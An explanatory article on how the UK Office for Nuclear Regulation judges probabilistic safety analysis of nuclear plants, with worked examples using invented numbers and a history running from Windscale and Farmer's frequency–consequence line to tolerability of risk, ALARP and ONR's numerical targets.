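# How UK nuclear regulators judge the adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis

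## What a probabilistic safety analysis is and who judges it

Probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) estimates how often a nuclear plant could have accidents of each severity, and which failures would cause them. Engineers build a logical model of the plant, assign a frequency or probability to each thing that can go wrong, and calculate how the failures combine. American engineers call it probabilistic risk assessment, and other industries use versions of it.

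In Great Britain, the organisation legally responsible for a plant's safety, which the regulator calls the dutyholder, produces the probabilistic safety analysis (PSA). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether it is adequate. Checking the arithmetic is the easy part. If a PSA puts the frequency of a serious accident at once in a million years, no plant will run long enough to show whether the figure is right, so inspectors have to judge the model behind it: which events the analysts included, where they found their data, and how they dealt with what they did not know.

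### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts begin by listing initiating faults, the events that could start an accident, such as a pipe break, a loss of the grid connection, an operator opening the wrong valve or an earthquake. For each fault, or group of similar faults, they draw a diagram called an event tree. It starts with the initiating fault and branches at every safety function the plant then needs, such as shutting down the reactor or starting the cooling pumps. By convention, according to ONR's *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024), the line runs up the page where a function succeeds and down where it fails. Each route through the diagram is a fault sequence, which in the simplest case ends with the fuel either intact or damaged.

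An event tree records that the cooling failed, and analysts draw a fault tree to show why. They put the failure of a whole system at the top ("no power from the diesel generators") and work down to the individual failures that could cause it, such as a starter motor that jams or a fuel valve that a technician left shut. Logic gates connect the layers. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Analysts need to know the system well to draw the tree properly, so they often first list how each component can fail and with what effect.

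They then link the two kinds of tree, so that a fault tree sits behind each branch point of the event tree. From the linked model a computer program can extract every smallest combination of events that is sufficient to damage the fuel. Engineers call such a combination a minimal cut set. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating fault multiplied by the probability of each further failure, and as long as the probabilities are small, the total is close to the sum over all the combinations:

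frequency of fuel damage ≈ Σ (initiating fault frequency × product of the failure probabilities)

For a power reactor this total is the core damage frequency.

### An illustrative example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a plant loses grid power 0.05 times a year, or once in twenty years on average. Two diesel generators stand by to replace it, and each fails when needed with probability 0.02. A single cause, such as a bad batch of diesel or the same maintenance mistake on each machine, can also disable both, with probability 0.001. Engineers call this a common cause failure. If both generators fail, a backup cooling system can still protect the reactor fuel, but it fails with probability 0.01.

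| What has to go wrong | Calculation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, each diesel fails independently, backup cooling fails | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.01 | 2 in 10 million a year |
| Grid lost, common cause disables both diesels, backup cooling fails | 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 5 in 10 million a year |
| Total | | 7 in 10 million a year |

The common cause contributes more than the two independent failures together, although 0.001 looks like the least worrying number. A third diesel of the same type, open to the same common cause, would almost eliminate the 2 from independent failures but leave the 5 from the common cause unchanged. If the owner instead replaced one of the two diesels with a different make, and this halved the common cause probability, the total would fall to 4.5 without an extra machine.

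The multiplication is valid only if the backup cooling fails independently of the diesels. Suppose the diesels and the backup cooling need the same battery to start, and the battery fails with probability 0.0005. An analyst who solved the diesel and cooling trees separately and multiplied the results would get about 1 in a million a year. But losing the grid and the battery is enough to damage the fuel, and that combination alone has a frequency of 25 in a million a year. Only an analyst who links the trees will see that the battery appears in both. ONR uses this linking to distinguish PSA from quantitative risk analysis (QRA), a simpler approach in which analysts typically use event trees or fault trees without integrating them, and look less closely at common causes, human error and uncertainty.

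### Levels 1, 2 and 3

Everything so far belongs to Level 1, the part of a PSA that runs from the initiating fault to damaged fuel. Damaged fuel may not harm anyone, because a reactor normally has a containment, the structures that hold radioactive material in. In a Level 2 analysis, engineers model how the accident progresses physically and how the containment responds. They sort the outcomes into release categories, each with a source term that describes which radioactive substances escape, how much of each, and when. In a Level 3 analysis, they follow each release into the environment and estimate its effects on people.

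If the illustrative plant's containment failed in one in ten such accidents, Level 2 would give a release frequency of 7 in 100 million years. A Level 3 analysis would then estimate the doses people off the site might receive and the deaths that might follow. Dutyholders need Level 3 because ONR's numerical targets for accidents (figures for dose and frequency against which inspectors compare a plant) concern harm to people, not damage to fuel. The three levels come from light water reactors, the most common type. Some other designs may have no clear line between Level 1 and Level 2.

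### Realistic and cautious analysis

A best estimate is the most realistic value that analysts can obtain, without deliberate bias. A conservative value is chosen to err towards the worse outcome. ONR expects analysts to build a PSA on best estimates wherever possible because people use a PSA to compare risks, and being more cautious about some risks than others distorts the comparison.

Suppose the analysts of the illustrative plant have little data on the backup cooling and cautiously assume a failure probability of 0.1, when the realistic value is 0.01. The calculated frequency of loss-of-grid sequences rises from 7 to 70 in 10 million a year. If pipe breaks realistically contribute 30 in 10 million, the owner will improve the power supplies when the money would be better spent on the pipes. ONR accepts some conservatism where uncertainty is high, because the alternative may be unjustifiable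 optimism. In that case, analysts should also test how much the results depend on the cautious assumption.

Conservatism belongs in design basis analysis (DBA), the older, deterministic way of arguing that a plant is safe. The analysts take a defined set of faults and show that the plant's safety measures cope with each of them. Under ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), they may leave out faults inside the plant that start less often than about once in 100,000 years, and natural hazards with a cautiously estimated frequency below once in 10,000 years. For each remaining fault they assume the worst single failure in the safety measures, the worst maintenance state that the operating rules permit and the least favourable starting condition. They take no credit for ordinary equipment that might help. Then they calculate, again conservatively, whether at least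 one barrier around the radioactive material stays intact and whether anyone receives a significant dose. They do not quantify the risk, so they do not use the 0.02 when they analyse the two diesels. The assumed single failure removes one diesel, and if the operating rules allow the other to be out for maintenance at the time, none is left. The operator must then forbid that maintenance, install a third diesel, or show that the backup cooling can do the job to the standard that DBA requires.

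Severe accident analysis (SAA) concerns accidents in which the design basis measures have failed or an event has overwhelmed them. ONR defines a severe accident as one that could give someone off the site a dose above 100 millisieverts, or one that moves a substantial quantity of radioactive material within the plant and threatens the remaining barriers. Analysts spend little time on how the plant reached the degraded state. They start from that state, usually with best-estimate methods, and study how it could get worse and what could be done about it. One reason ONR gives for SAA is that the DBA or the PSA "may be incorrect or incomplete". ONR also does not accept low frequency alone as grounds for leaving out a severe accident state, even if the frequency meets a probabilistic criterion. This follows from the principle of practical elimination, under which a safety case should show that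 such a state is physically impossible, or that design provisions make it extremely unlikely with a high degree of confidence. For the newest reactors, SAA has led designers to propose core catchers, which hold and cool molten fuel after it escapes the reactor vessel. At older sites, it has led to better emergency power supplies for a long loss of the grid.

ONR expects fault analysis to include DBA, PSA and SAA as far as each suits the plant. Almost every safety submission needs some DBA. PSA is for power reactors, complex plants and any others that might come near the numerical targets. SAA is for the highest hazards.

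### Licence, safety case and principles

With certain exceptions, the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids installing or operating a nuclear installation on a site without a licence from ONR. The Act also lets ONR attach conditions to the licence in the interests of safety. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), an article by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, gives the number of standard conditions as 36.

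Two licence conditions matter most here. Licence Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify the limits within which it must operate. Licence Condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the installation is safe at each stage of its life. ONR's June 2026 guide, *Safety cases*, stresses that the dutyholder owns this argument and is its main user. ONR also expects the dutyholder to show in the safety case that it has met its general duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The industry usually calls this duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable".

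The licence therefore requires an adequate safety case. In its guidance to inspectors, ONR interprets this to mean that the case for a complex and hazardous plant includes a PSA alongside the deterministic analysis. ONR's list of symptoms of a poor safety case includes using PSA to justify "doing nothing" without any account of its limitations, such as uncertainties or biases.

ONR receives some analyses before any licence exists. A vendor can ask for generic design assessment (GDA), a step-by-step review of a reactor design that is not yet tied to a site. Licence conditions do not bind the vendor at that stage, but ONR applies the same broad principles to the developing safety case and counts such vendors as dutyholders in its PSA guides.

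Inspectors judge all of this mainly against the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), which ONR publishes for them. ONR says the SAPs' primary purpose is to give inspectors a framework for consistent judgements. They are not law, and ONR warns that they are not sufficient as design or operational standards. Most of them use the word "should", but the few fundamental principles at the front use "must" because they reflect legal duties. Inspectors pick out the principles that fit the case, and they are supposed to put the overall balance of safety ahead of satisfying each principle one by one. A dutyholder may take a different route if it can demonstrate an equivalent outcome, though ONR may then need to examine the case in greater depth. This burden of proof gives the SAPs a good deal of force in practice.

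Inspectors have been using the 2014 edition, which received minor revisions in January 2020. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), ONR consulted on a replacement from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December. Until that version appears, the 2014 edition stands. The consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), leaves the principles' legal status largely unchanged, and in most cases they are not directly legal requirements.

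### The two guides on PSA and the people who use them

Below the SAPs, ONR has technical assessment guides (TAGs), each of which explains to inspectors how to apply the principles to one subject. Two of them cover PSA, and ONR issued the current versions of both in September 2024. TAG-030, *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024), is for PSA specialists and contains the detailed expectations for each part of a reactor's analysis. ONR says that it did not write the guide for dutyholders and that they should not read it as a prescriptive set of legal requirements. Dutyholders may use other methods if these lead to equally valid outcomes, and inspectors judge those methods on their merits, with outside experts if necessary. TAG-030 concentrates on risks to the public, and a separate guide covers the risk to workers on the site more fully.

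TAG-116, the guide on the use of PSA, is for everybody else at ONR. It exists because a PSA draws on nearly every engineering discipline, so one specialist cannot check all the inputs. On the illustrative plant, an electrical inspector might help assess the figure of 0.05 for loss of the grid. Mechanical and electrical inspectors could look at where the diesel failure data came from. If operators had to start the backup cooling by hand, a human factors inspector would examine the task and how they might get it wrong, while the PSA specialist looked at the probability the analysts had assigned to that error.

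The 0.001 figure for the common cause matters most and is the hardest to check. If the operator tested both diesels every month, it would wait more than eighty years, on average, to see a single such failure, so the plant's own records provide almost no evidence about it. The analysts have to borrow a value from other plants, and an inspector has to decide whether those plants are similar enough.

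## 1957–1987: from the worst credible accident to accident frequencies

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), the state body that developed nuclear technology, used the reactor to make plutonium for weapons. Filters failed to stop two large releases of radioactive material. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the first drifted north-east, and the second went south-east over England and on to western Europe. A later reassessment estimated that 20,000 curies (an old unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 escaped, along with 600 curies of caesium-137 and 2 of strontium-90. Cows that eat contaminated grass pass iodine-131 into their milk, so officials worried most about young children. At first they banned milk from 17 farms, and the UKAEA paid farmers £60,000 for the milk they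 poured away.

Commercial nuclear power stations were already under construction when Parliament required a licence for them in the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959. The government set up the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, under the Ministry of Power to assess the applications.

### The maximum credible accident

The Inspectorate's early assessments used what engineers called the maximum credible accident. Assessors listed what could go wrong, set aside anything they could not reasonably believe would happen, and showed that the design would limit the consequences of the worst accident that remained. *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events* (Critchley, 1984), a London doctoral thesis, defends this approach and includes as an example a revised version of a 1962 Inspectorate report on core temperatures in Magnox reactors, Britain's first commercial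 type. Critchley treats "design basis accident" as another name for the maximum credible accident, and modern design basis analysis (DBA) descends from this approach.

The method depended heavily on the definition of "credible". In Critchley's glossary, an accident is credible if the sequence of events can run to completion, and incredible if it would need mechanisms beyond reasonable belief, though he adds that the first definition has many variants. An accident just inside the boundary might force the designer to add a costly safeguard, while one just outside it was left out of the analysis. Engineers also could not use the method to distinguish between two credible accidents, even if one was a hundred times more likely than the other. Critchley defends the method as a way to give the design office a target rather than to make predictions, and notes that engineers could still use reliability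 figures where they had them.

### Farmer's line

F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UKAEA, proposed an alternative at an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) symposium in Vienna in April 1967. His paper, "Siting Criteria – A New Approach", appeared in the IAEA's proceedings, *Containment and Siting of Nuclear Power Plants*. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), Farmer thought regulation by design basis accidents was arbitrary. He wanted to analyse "a spectrum of events with associated probabilities and associated consequences".

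He measured the size of an accident by the curies of iodine-131 it would release. On a graph of frequency against release, both on logarithmic scales, he drew a line sloping downwards. An accident was acceptable if it fell below the line. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, a review for the US Department of Energy, report that he also proposed an overall criterion of less than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year.

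A designer would estimate how often each possible accident would happen and how much iodine it would release, then plot it as a point. If the point lay above the line, the designer could make the accident rarer, perhaps with a second, independent shutdown system, or make the release smaller with better containment or filters. The slope of the line determined how large a cut in release was equivalent to a given cut in frequency, a comparison that the maximum credible accident did not allow. Farmer's slope was −1.5, so an accident with ten times the release had to be about 32 times rarer (10 to the power 1.5). If an accident was ten times too frequent for its size, the designer could either cut its frequency tenfold or cut its release by a factor of about 4.6.

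Farmer made the line this steep because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. A release of 20,000 curies, the Windscale figure, would have to be about 90 times rarer than a release of 1,000 curies. Making it 20 times rarer would have kept the average amount of iodine released per year the same.

Later British papers, by Farmer and his colleague J. R. Beattie among others, gave the line a slope of −1. To calculate the total risk, analysts assumed one group of accidents for each tenfold step in size, up to some largest release. The arithmetic shows what the change of slope did, taking the 1,000-curie accident as 1:

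| Iodine release (curies) | Permitted frequency, slope −1.5 | Average iodine per year, slope −1.5 | Permitted frequency, slope −1 | Average iodine per year, slope −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The total approaches a limit with the original slope because larger accidents add less and less to it. With a slope of −1, each step up in accident size adds the same amount, so the total depends on the largest accident the analysts include.

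### Objections to the line

Farmer's estimate of total risk relied on his expectation that only a few accidents at any reactor would lie close to the line. Other analysts calculated the total risk directly from the line, by integrating it, and Okrent (1975), in *On Limit-Line Curves in Risk Evaluation*, objected that this could come out too low. The line limits each accident sequence separately. The real total is a sum over all of them:

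average release per year = Σ (release in each sequence × its frequency)

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the line permits a release of 1,000 curies once in 10,000 years, and that fifty sequences could each cause such a release slightly less often. Every sequence passes, yet the reactor would have a 1,000-curie release about once in 200 years. An analyst could also bring a failing sequence under the line by describing it as ten sequences, each a tenth as frequent. Okrent proposed using a detailed analysis of the reactor's faults to work out how frequency is distributed over releases of every size, and then adding up the frequencies. Lindell, of Sweden's radiation protection institute, made a related complaint in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* that people sometimes misread the line as a curve of how probable accidents of each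 size are.

This objection seems decisive against using the line to measure total risk, but not against judging accidents by frequency and size together. The core damage frequency in a modern PSA avoids the problem because it is a sum over all combinations of failures.

The line also took no account of where the reactor stood. A curie of iodine does more harm if it is released upwind of a city than on a remote headland, and as Griesmeyer and Okrent point out, someone would have to estimate the deaths for each site separately. Beattie (1975) assumed that a reactor could be made to conform to the line, calculated the highest risk to any individual member of the public, and suggested that it would be negligible. In 1978 and 1979, G. H. Kinchin, of the UKAEA's Safety and Reliability Directorate, proposed limits on the risk of death instead of limits on releases. His limit on an individual's risk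 of delayed death from cancer was thirty times higher than his limit on the risk of dying soon after an accident. He thought that the risk of many early deaths at once from a hundred British reactors should be roughly comparable with that from meteorites. He added that such goals needed to be supported by good engineering practice and quality assurance.

### The American study and the argument in Britain

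In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of major reactor accidents. Nearly 60 experts worked on the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which came out in 1975. They built fault trees for two American designs and combined them with data on component failures. Wellock calls the study the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind.

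Critchley reproduces Rasmussen's explanation of the study's best-known figure, the chance of the worst accident at a given plant:

1 in 1,000 years (an event that could start it) × 1 in 1,000 (the safety systems fail) × 1 in 10 (the worst weather) × 1 in 100 (the most people in the path) = once in 1,000 million years

A factor of 1,000 in that result comes from the weather and where people live, not from the engineering. The result also holds only if the four factors are independent. If whatever started the accident also weakened the safety systems, so that they failed one time in ten, the worst accident would be a hundred times more likely.

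American critics attacked the study's comparisons with other risks, its incomplete data, errors in its calculations and its limited peer review. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, reporting to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees but judged that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The Commission partly rejected the study in 1979. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania later that year restored much of the study's credibility, because Rasmussen's team had identified the kinds of weakness that led to it.

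Around the same time, reactor vendors and regulators disagreed widely over how likely a reactor was to fail to shut down after an ordinary disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater. General Electric, a vendor, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Great Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Common cause failures accounted for much of the difference. In one such failure, a single defect had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

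In Britain the argument set engineers against the bodies that advised government. Critchley reports that two inquiries favoured quantified probability and disparaged the maximum credible accident. The physicist Brian Flowers chaired the first, which reported in 1976. The lawyer Roger Parker chaired the second, on a reprocessing plant planned for Windscale, which reported in 1978. That year the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety, which by then included the Inspectorate, published a quantified study of the petrochemical plants around Canvey Island in the Thames estuary.

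Critchley argued that the chance of a catastrophe could not be calculated as a frequency, because each catastrophe is unique and belongs to no stable series of similar events. In his view, the study's once-in-1,000-million-years accident was "metaphysical" and would never happen, but a catastrophe outside the sequences the analysts had considered remained possible. He also complained that the analysts studied a design when the danger lay in the plant as built and operated, and that long lead times prevented them from updating the analysis to include later changes. He suspected that administrators liked the method because it gave them simple numbers and because they could blame it for their mistakes.

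The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because a PSA does not need a record of catastrophes. Analysts estimate the frequency of a rare event from those of more common ones, such as diesel generators failing to start, for which records exist. The points about unimagined sequences and the plant as built are harder to answer. Critchley conceded that the method was excellent at exposing weaknesses in a design and showing where money for safeguards was badly spread. He wanted quantified analysis to supplement engineering judgement, which is close to the position the Inspectorate took.

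### The first Safety Assessment Principles

Station designers took up the method slowly. After Magnox, Britain built advanced gas-cooled reactors (AGRs). ONR says that the first five AGR stations (Hinkley Point B, Hunterston B, Dungeness B, Heysham 1 and Hartlepool) were designed and built on deterministic arguments, without a PSA. Their owners added PSAs once the reactors were running, and some parts of these, especially on hazards, still follow the deterministic case closely. The last two stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, were the first designed using a PSA. It led the designers to separate safety equipment better, so that one hazard was less likely to disable all of it. That PSA covered the reactor only at power, and none of the PSAs for these stations models the reactor while it is shut down.

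The Inspectorate published its first Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs), for power reactors, in 1979, and a set for nuclear chemical plants in 1983. Both opened with five fundamental principles derived from the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection. None of the five, as restated in HSE's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear plants* (1992), contains a frequency. Two of them require all reasonably practicable steps to prevent accidents and to minimise their radiological consequences.

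The early principles also let applicants argue a "special case" for equipment that was hard to justify in the normal way, and several did so. The most obvious example was the pressure vessel, the thick steel shell around the core of a water-cooled reactor. The Inspectorate later explained that some items have no usable failure rate, so their contribution to the total risk cannot be calculated in a PSA, and inspectors have to satisfy themselves by engineering judgement that it is not excessive.

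### The Sizewell B inquiry

In the early 1980s the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which ran the power stations of England and Wales, applied to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell on the Suffolk coast. No British power station used this American type of reactor, which Rasmussen's team had studied. Sir Frank Layfield held a public inquiry from 1983 to 1985. Critchley, writing during the inquiry, described a "massive investigation" on quantitative lines that the CEGB had submitted in support of its case. The inquiry could therefore consider a probabilistic study of a particular plant before construction started. According to ONR, the station that the CEGB eventually built has a PSA of broad scope, which includes hazards and the periods when the reactor is shut down, and its operator now uses it routinely.

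HSE's 1992 edition of the SAPs, which incorporated the changes that followed the inquiry, explains how the Inspectorate weighed such studies. PSA was the final step in accident analysis and required the analysts to know the design in some detail. Every figure involved a good deal of expert judgement, because failure data might be missing and physical processes might have to be predicted for conditions that no test could reproduce. Inspectors could judge the figures only because they had already put so much effort into assessing the engineering. HSE compared the principles to a yardstick, with the probabilistic principles as the numbers marked on it and the engineering principles as "the solid basis of the stick itself".

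In his 1987 report, Layfield found that the CEGB's design safety criteria differed from the Inspectorate's SAPs, and he recommended that the two bodies re-examine both documents and remove avoidable inconsistencies. He also recommended that HSE publish its thinking on risk assessment for discussion. The SAPs set out what inspectors should look for, but HSE had not yet explained in public how much risk from a nuclear power station people should be asked to accept, or why. In 1988 the Inspectorate amended the SAPs, and HSE published a discussion paper, *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*.

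## 1987–2001: tolerable risk, ALARP and gross disproportion

The law requires risks to be reduced "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase the Court of Appeal explained in 1949, but it set no figures for this duty. HSE did so in a 1988 discussion paper. It extended this approach in 2001, and ONR still bases its numerical targets on it.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

The 1949 case arose after a miner was killed when an underground roadway collapsed. According to *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), UKOPA's guide for pipeline operators, it was the first in which the Court of Appeal considered what "reasonably practicable" meant. The judges weighed the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it, and held that cost counts for less as the risk grows. A Ministry of Defence leaflet (2013) gives the usual modern wording. The dutyholder balances the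 risk against the sacrifice, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may stop only when the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant relative to the sacrifice.

A duty to do whatever is "practicable" is stricter than a duty to do what is "reasonably practicable", because the dutyholder must take any measure that current knowledge allows, whatever it costs. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis lets the dutyholder stop as soon as a measure costs more than it is worth, but the Edwards test requires them to continue until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers owe the "reasonably practicable" duty to their own staff (section 2) and to other people (section 3).

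Inspectors apply the test using ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (TAG-005, current edition October 2025). They ask what more the dutyholder could do to reduce the risk, and why it should not do so. The duty covers any reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm within the dutyholder's control, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Inspectors disregard whether the dutyholder can afford a measure and hold small companies to the same standard as large ones.

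In familiar situations, relevant good practice usually determines whether a dutyholder has done enough to reduce a risk. ONR uses this term for the precautions that normally reduce a similar risk as far as the law requires. "Good" means good enough to satisfy the law, which may be less than the best practice available. ONR does not usually accept a lower standard of protection, whatever method the dutyholder uses.

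### The three regions

The barrister Michael Barnes examined HSE's discussion paper closely at a public inquiry into another proposed station, at Hinkley Point in Somerset. HSE revised the paper in 1992 to take account of his findings and public comments. The figures below come from the revised version.

HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk if they are willing to live with it in return for some benefit, and are confident that someone is controlling it properly. They still want it kept under review and reduced further where possible. People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. HSE insisted that the final judgement was not for experts alone to make, because other people had to bear the risk.

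It then divided risks into three regions:

- Above an upper limit, a risk is intolerable, and nobody can justify it in ordinary circumstances.
- Between the limits, a risk is tolerable only if the dutyholder has made it as low as reasonably practicable.
- Below a lower limit, a risk is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for improvements as long as it is satisfied that the risk will stay that low.

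HSE already regulated asbestos, lead and radioactive materials in a similar way. It set an exposure limit that employers could not exceed, and required them to reduce exposure further if that was reasonably practicable.

In the middle region, how much employers must spend depends on the size of the risk. Just below the upper limit, they must keep spending until spending more would be grossly disproportionate, which may mean considerable effort for a marginal improvement. Near the lower limit, HSE thought it might not be worth spending anything.

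| Annual risk of death | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of the tolerable region | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | none | 1 in 100,000 |
| Upper limit of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

### Where the figures came from

HSE based the limits mostly on risks that people already ran. It set the limit for workers at a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, the highest that any substantial group of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran a higher risk.

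HSE then said that the limit for the public had to be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers, and set it at 1 in 10,000 a year. It did not calculate the factor of ten, but noted that the result happened to equal the average annual risk of dying in a traffic accident. For the lower limit it chose 1 in a million a year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. HSE conceded that this risk was not negligible, but thought that people did not change their behaviour because of a risk that small if they got some benefit and proper precautions were taken. For comparison, a man of 40 had about a 1 in 600 chance of dying within a year from any cause.

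Barnes proposed stricter limits of 1 in 100,000 a year for members of the public and 1 in 5,000 for the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for the public at any large industrial plant, but adopted Barnes's 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, because new stations could achieve it. HSE did not adopt the average limit for workers, because the average depended on who was counted. If 100 radiation workers each ran a risk of 1 in 2,500, a station could reach an average of 1 in 5,000 by including 100 office staff who ran almost no risk.

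This reasoning shows what people put up with in the 1980s, which may differ from what they would agree to if asked. Workers in dangerous jobs are paid and can usually leave, while a family living near a reactor may gain little from it and be unable to move. HSE acknowledged that equal risks from different hazards do not mean the same thing to everyone, and that people want involuntary risks to be much lower than the ones they choose. The tenfold difference between the limits for workers and the public partly allows for this, but another regulator could reasonably have chosen a factor of five or fifty.

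HSE also counted a cancer death decades after exposure as equal to a sudden death at work. It admitted that this biased the comparison against radiation, so in this respect the limits are stricter for nuclear plants than they look.

HSE estimated that most people living near a station that met the revised SAPs would face a total risk, from normal operation and accidents, at or near 1 in a million a year. A few might be slightly above the 1 in 100,000 benchmark.

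In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (R2P2) extended the framework to all risks under the 1974 Act. It kept the upper limits of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 and the lower limit of 1 in a million.

### From regions to safety levels and objectives

Inspectors could not apply the three regions directly to a reactor design, because designers calculate how often a pipe breaks or how large a dose a release would cause, not whether a resident's risk of death is tolerable. In the 1992 edition of the SAPs, HSE turned the upper limit of tolerability into basic safety limits and told inspectors not to consider a proposed plant for licensing unless it met them. ONR now calls them basic safety levels (BSLs) and says a new facility should at least meet them.

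Each limit had a corresponding lower level, the basic safety objective (BSO). HSE defined the BSO as the point below which the Inspectorate's effort would be more useful on other tasks than on further study of the case. Below that point, inspectors could limit themselves to checking that the licensee's estimates were valid. In ONR's framework today, the BSO marks the start of the broadly acceptable region.

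For accidents, the 1992 edition set limits on the frequency of different doses to the public, on workers' risk of death, on large releases and on accidental nuclear chain reactions outside reactors. It also limited the frequency of plant damage, which in a reactor meant a degraded core, to 1 in 10,000 a year. Most of these quantities stood in for the risk to people. HSE chose them because they were closely tied to the plant's design and operation, so that the licensee did not need to analyse all the off-site effects in full.

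The current edition has no target for core damage, although regulators in many countries use one. A dutyholder may propose a target, which inspectors then take into account.

### The current targets for accidents

The 2014 edition has nine numerical targets. Targets 1 to 3 concern doses in normal operation, Target 4 concerns design basis analysis, and ONR uses Targets 5 to 8 to judge the results of a PSA. Target 9 concerns accidents that could kill 100 or more people. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), and the frequencies and risks are per year.

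| Target | What it limits | What it is summed over | Dose (mSv) | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Risk of death to a person on the site | All accidents at the site | – | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 6 | Frequency of an accident that could give a dose to a person on the site | Nothing: applies to any single accident in a facility | 2–20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| | | | 20–200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
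| | | | 200–2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| | | | Over 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 7 | Risk of death to a person off the site | All accidents at the site | – | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 8 | Frequency of accidents that could give a dose to a person off the site | All accidents in that dose band at one facility | 0.1–1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| | | | 1–10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
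| | | | 10–100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| | | | 100–1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| | | | Over 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Targets 5 and 7 have the same figures, although R2P2 allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public. The figures match because normal operation can take up most of the workers' limit. At ONR's rate of 4% per sievert (1,000 mSv), a worker who received the legal maximum of 20 mSv every year would run a risk of death of about 8 in 10,000 a year. That would leave about 2 in 10,000 of R2P2's limit of 1 in 1,000 for accidents. ONR set the level slightly lower, at 1 in 10,000, because risks to workers are hard to estimate. If workers at a site receive much smaller doses in normal operation, the dutyholder may argue for a higher level of accident risk.

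Dutyholders usually apply Target 8 off the site, because most safety cases concern one facility and hardly change the risk from the whole site. Analysts calculate the dose to a hypothetical person at the nearest home or one kilometre away, whichever is nearer, or at the point of greatest dose if that is further away. They assume this person stays directly downwind for the whole release. Targets 7 and 8 both use best-estimate analysis, but for Target 7 analysts can also allow for the chance that the wind blows in another direction.

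The levels in Target 8 can be converted into a risk of death. ONR takes death as certain above 1,000 mSv, and puts the risk to the general public at 5% per sievert. At the top of the 100–1,000 mSv band, a facility that just meets the level therefore contributes:

1 in 1,000 × 1 sievert × 5% per sievert = 5 in 100,000 a year

Each of the three lower bands also contributes 5 in 100,000, because the permitted frequency falls tenfold whenever the dose rises tenfold. Later British papers gave Farmer's line this same slope of −1. Accidents above 1,000 mSv add 10 in 100,000, which brings the total to 30 in 100,000. ONR then allows for changes in wind and weather and gets a risk of 1 or 2 in 100,000 to someone living nearby, which is close to the benchmark HSE adopted from Barnes.

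Target 8 applies to the total frequency in each dose band, so a dutyholder cannot meet it by splitting one accident into ten. Okrent said an analyst could do this with Farmer's line. ONR also suggests that no single class of accident should contribute more than about a tenth of the frequency in any band.

Target 6 does not have this protection, since it applies to accidents one at a time. ONR originally meant it to apply to the total, but found that this would be almost ten times more demanding than its other guidance. Applying it to single accidents relies on each worker being at risk from only a few kinds of accident, which may not be true in a complex chemical plant where the same operator works near many vessels. Inspectors therefore need to check the summed risk against Target 5, especially when several accidents come close to the levels in Target 6.

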